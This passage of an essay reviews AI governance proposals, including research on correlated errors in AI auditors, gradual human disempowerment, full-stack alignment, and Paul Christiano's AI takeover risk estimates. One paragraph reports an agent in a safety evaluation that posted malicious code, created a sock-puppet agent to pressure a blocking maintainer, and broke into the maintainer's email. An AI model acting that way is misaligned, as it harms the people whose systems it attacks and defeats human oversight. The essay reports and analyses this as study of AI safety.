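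Choosing two AI auditors from different companies may barely reduce the share of false claims that both miss. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on 15 models, using the models' internal activity to classify claims as true or false. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Much of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong, and a model that differs more from the first can also be less accurate.

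### Making the checks more independent

Giving the auditors different evidence should help more than using auditors from different suppliers. If all five rely on the firm's own spreadsheet, they will miss whatever the firm left out. The department could instead have one auditor compare selection rates, another submit paired applications and a human inspector interview rejected applicants, since a flaw in the firm's records wouldn't affect the interviews.

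Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect mistakes that two models share, even when nobody knows the right answer. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. An inspector could similarly ask whether a firm's algorithm favours men over otherwise equal women, and then whether it favours the women. In the models' written answers, this method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both had accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent will mostly fail in that way.

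Checks also depend on the participants being truly separate. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a failure that Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, described in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. Because a human maintainer was blocking it, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email.

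Software projects have the kind of roles that Evans and colleagues recommend. Contributors propose changes, users comment on them and maintainers decide. The agent undermined this arrangement by filling two of the roles itself. Any institution for agents will therefore need a reliable way to tell how many separate parties are taking part and who is responsible for each.

### Institutions that no longer need people

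*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think people could lose control of their society even if the labour department gets five honest, accurate and independent auditors and no agent rebels or breaks a rule.

They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, around 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.

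If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets its money from AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently, even while the economy appears booming.

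The argument applies closely to the labour department. Governments set up such departments because workers could vote and strike, and because the country needed their work. If firms stop hiring people, the auditors may still report accurately that no hiring algorithm discriminates, because there is hardly any hiring. Even if every agent in the department performs its role, someone will eventually ask why the department should be funded.

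Kulveit and colleagues agree with Evans and colleagues that aligning each AI system separately isn't enough, but the two groups draw different lessons from human institutions. Evans and colleagues treat courts and bureaucracies as templates with roles that either people or agents can fill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions served people largely because people had to fill those roles. Evans and colleagues do say that "humans remain in the loop", but they don't explain what would keep humans there once human involvement slowed everything down.

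History gives some support to both sides. Many political scientists have argued that governments that live on oil money can often ignore their citizens. Norway, the exception usually cited, was already a stable democracy when it found a major oilfield in 1969, and it has stayed one. Retired people also do well in many countries, mainly because they vote. So people can keep formal rights after their work is no longer needed, if they secure those rights early enough. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers, and pensioners live among people whose work the state depends on. Nobody has tested such rights in a country that needed almost no one's work.

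*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. That may be too simple, because households that lost their wages would stop buying things, and the companies paying for AI would lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI systems could come to direct more and more of the spending. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

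### Full-Stack Alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival proposal that starts with the purpose of institutions. It proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time with what people value. Its "stack" consists of AI systems and the companies, markets and governments that direct them, and has little to do with Bratton's six layers. An AI that does exactly what its company intends can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with everyone else's. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

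The proposal depends on "thick" models of value, structured descriptions of people's values and norms. Edelman and colleagues think that lists of preferences can't separate a lasting value from a passing wish, and that plain written principles are too loose to reason with. In the hiring example, click data might show that applicants prefer a two-minute form. A thick model might also record that they want someone to judge them on work they are proud of, and that this matters more to them than saving time. An employer's algorithm and the labour department's rules could then both reflect this.

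Evans and colleagues mostly rely on procedure, so they don't need everyone to agree about what makes hiring good, which is an advantage in a divided society. But they can't avoid the question altogether. They want government AI systems to hold explicit values such as equity and due process, and the four-fifths rule assumes that large differences between groups need a justification. Full-Stack Alignment makes such assumptions explicit, but this leads to an argument over who gets to write the model of value.

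The two proposals would work better together, since an auditor needs both a standard and some independence. But neither solves the problem of power. For example, a detailed record of what workers value won't protect them if no company or government needs anything from them.

### Bratton's slogan and Christiano's warning

In the Agentworld brief, Bratton writes "P(WEIRD) = HIGH" and "P(DOOM) = LOW", but gives no figure for either. He argues that intelligence on Earth has always grown through separate systems joining together, so a single mind that takes off alone would have no precedent. He also expects energy and the difficulty of coordination to limit how fast a society of agents can grow.

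Christiano began the first of three lectures in Toronto, on 9 November 2026, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

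A week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, or significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Few people would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and if the yearly risk of a takeover stayed at that level, it would come to about 27 per cent over three years (1 − 0.9³). Christiano's estimate is one expert's judgement rather than the result of a calculation, but Bratton gives even less support for calling the risk "low".

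Christiano and Bratton differ less about what AI will look like than they seem to. A takeover by millions of cooperating agents would also meet Christiano's definition, so Bratton's case against the lone superintelligence doesn't make doom unlikely. A society of agents is safer than a single machine only if some of the agents would notice and resist what the others were doing. If they are copies with the same flaws, or if they find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people, a trillion of them could be as dangerous as one. Bratton partly recognises this when he warns that a society of agents that are too alike may look stable just before they all fail together, a warning that is hard to reconcile with such a confident slogan.

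Christiano shares some of the doubts about RLHF. At the lectures, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for a high score and not for helping anyone. Christiano thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is a reason to want several independent safeguards, which institutional alignment could help provide.

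His immediate advice conflicts with Bratton's preference for rapid diffusion. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, if one country's companies slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and overtake them. Constantin reports that he admitted few people share his view. A pause would also give governments time to set up auditors and decide what those auditors may inspect. New York City's hiring law covers only one kind of software, and enforcement still began about 20 months after the council's vote.
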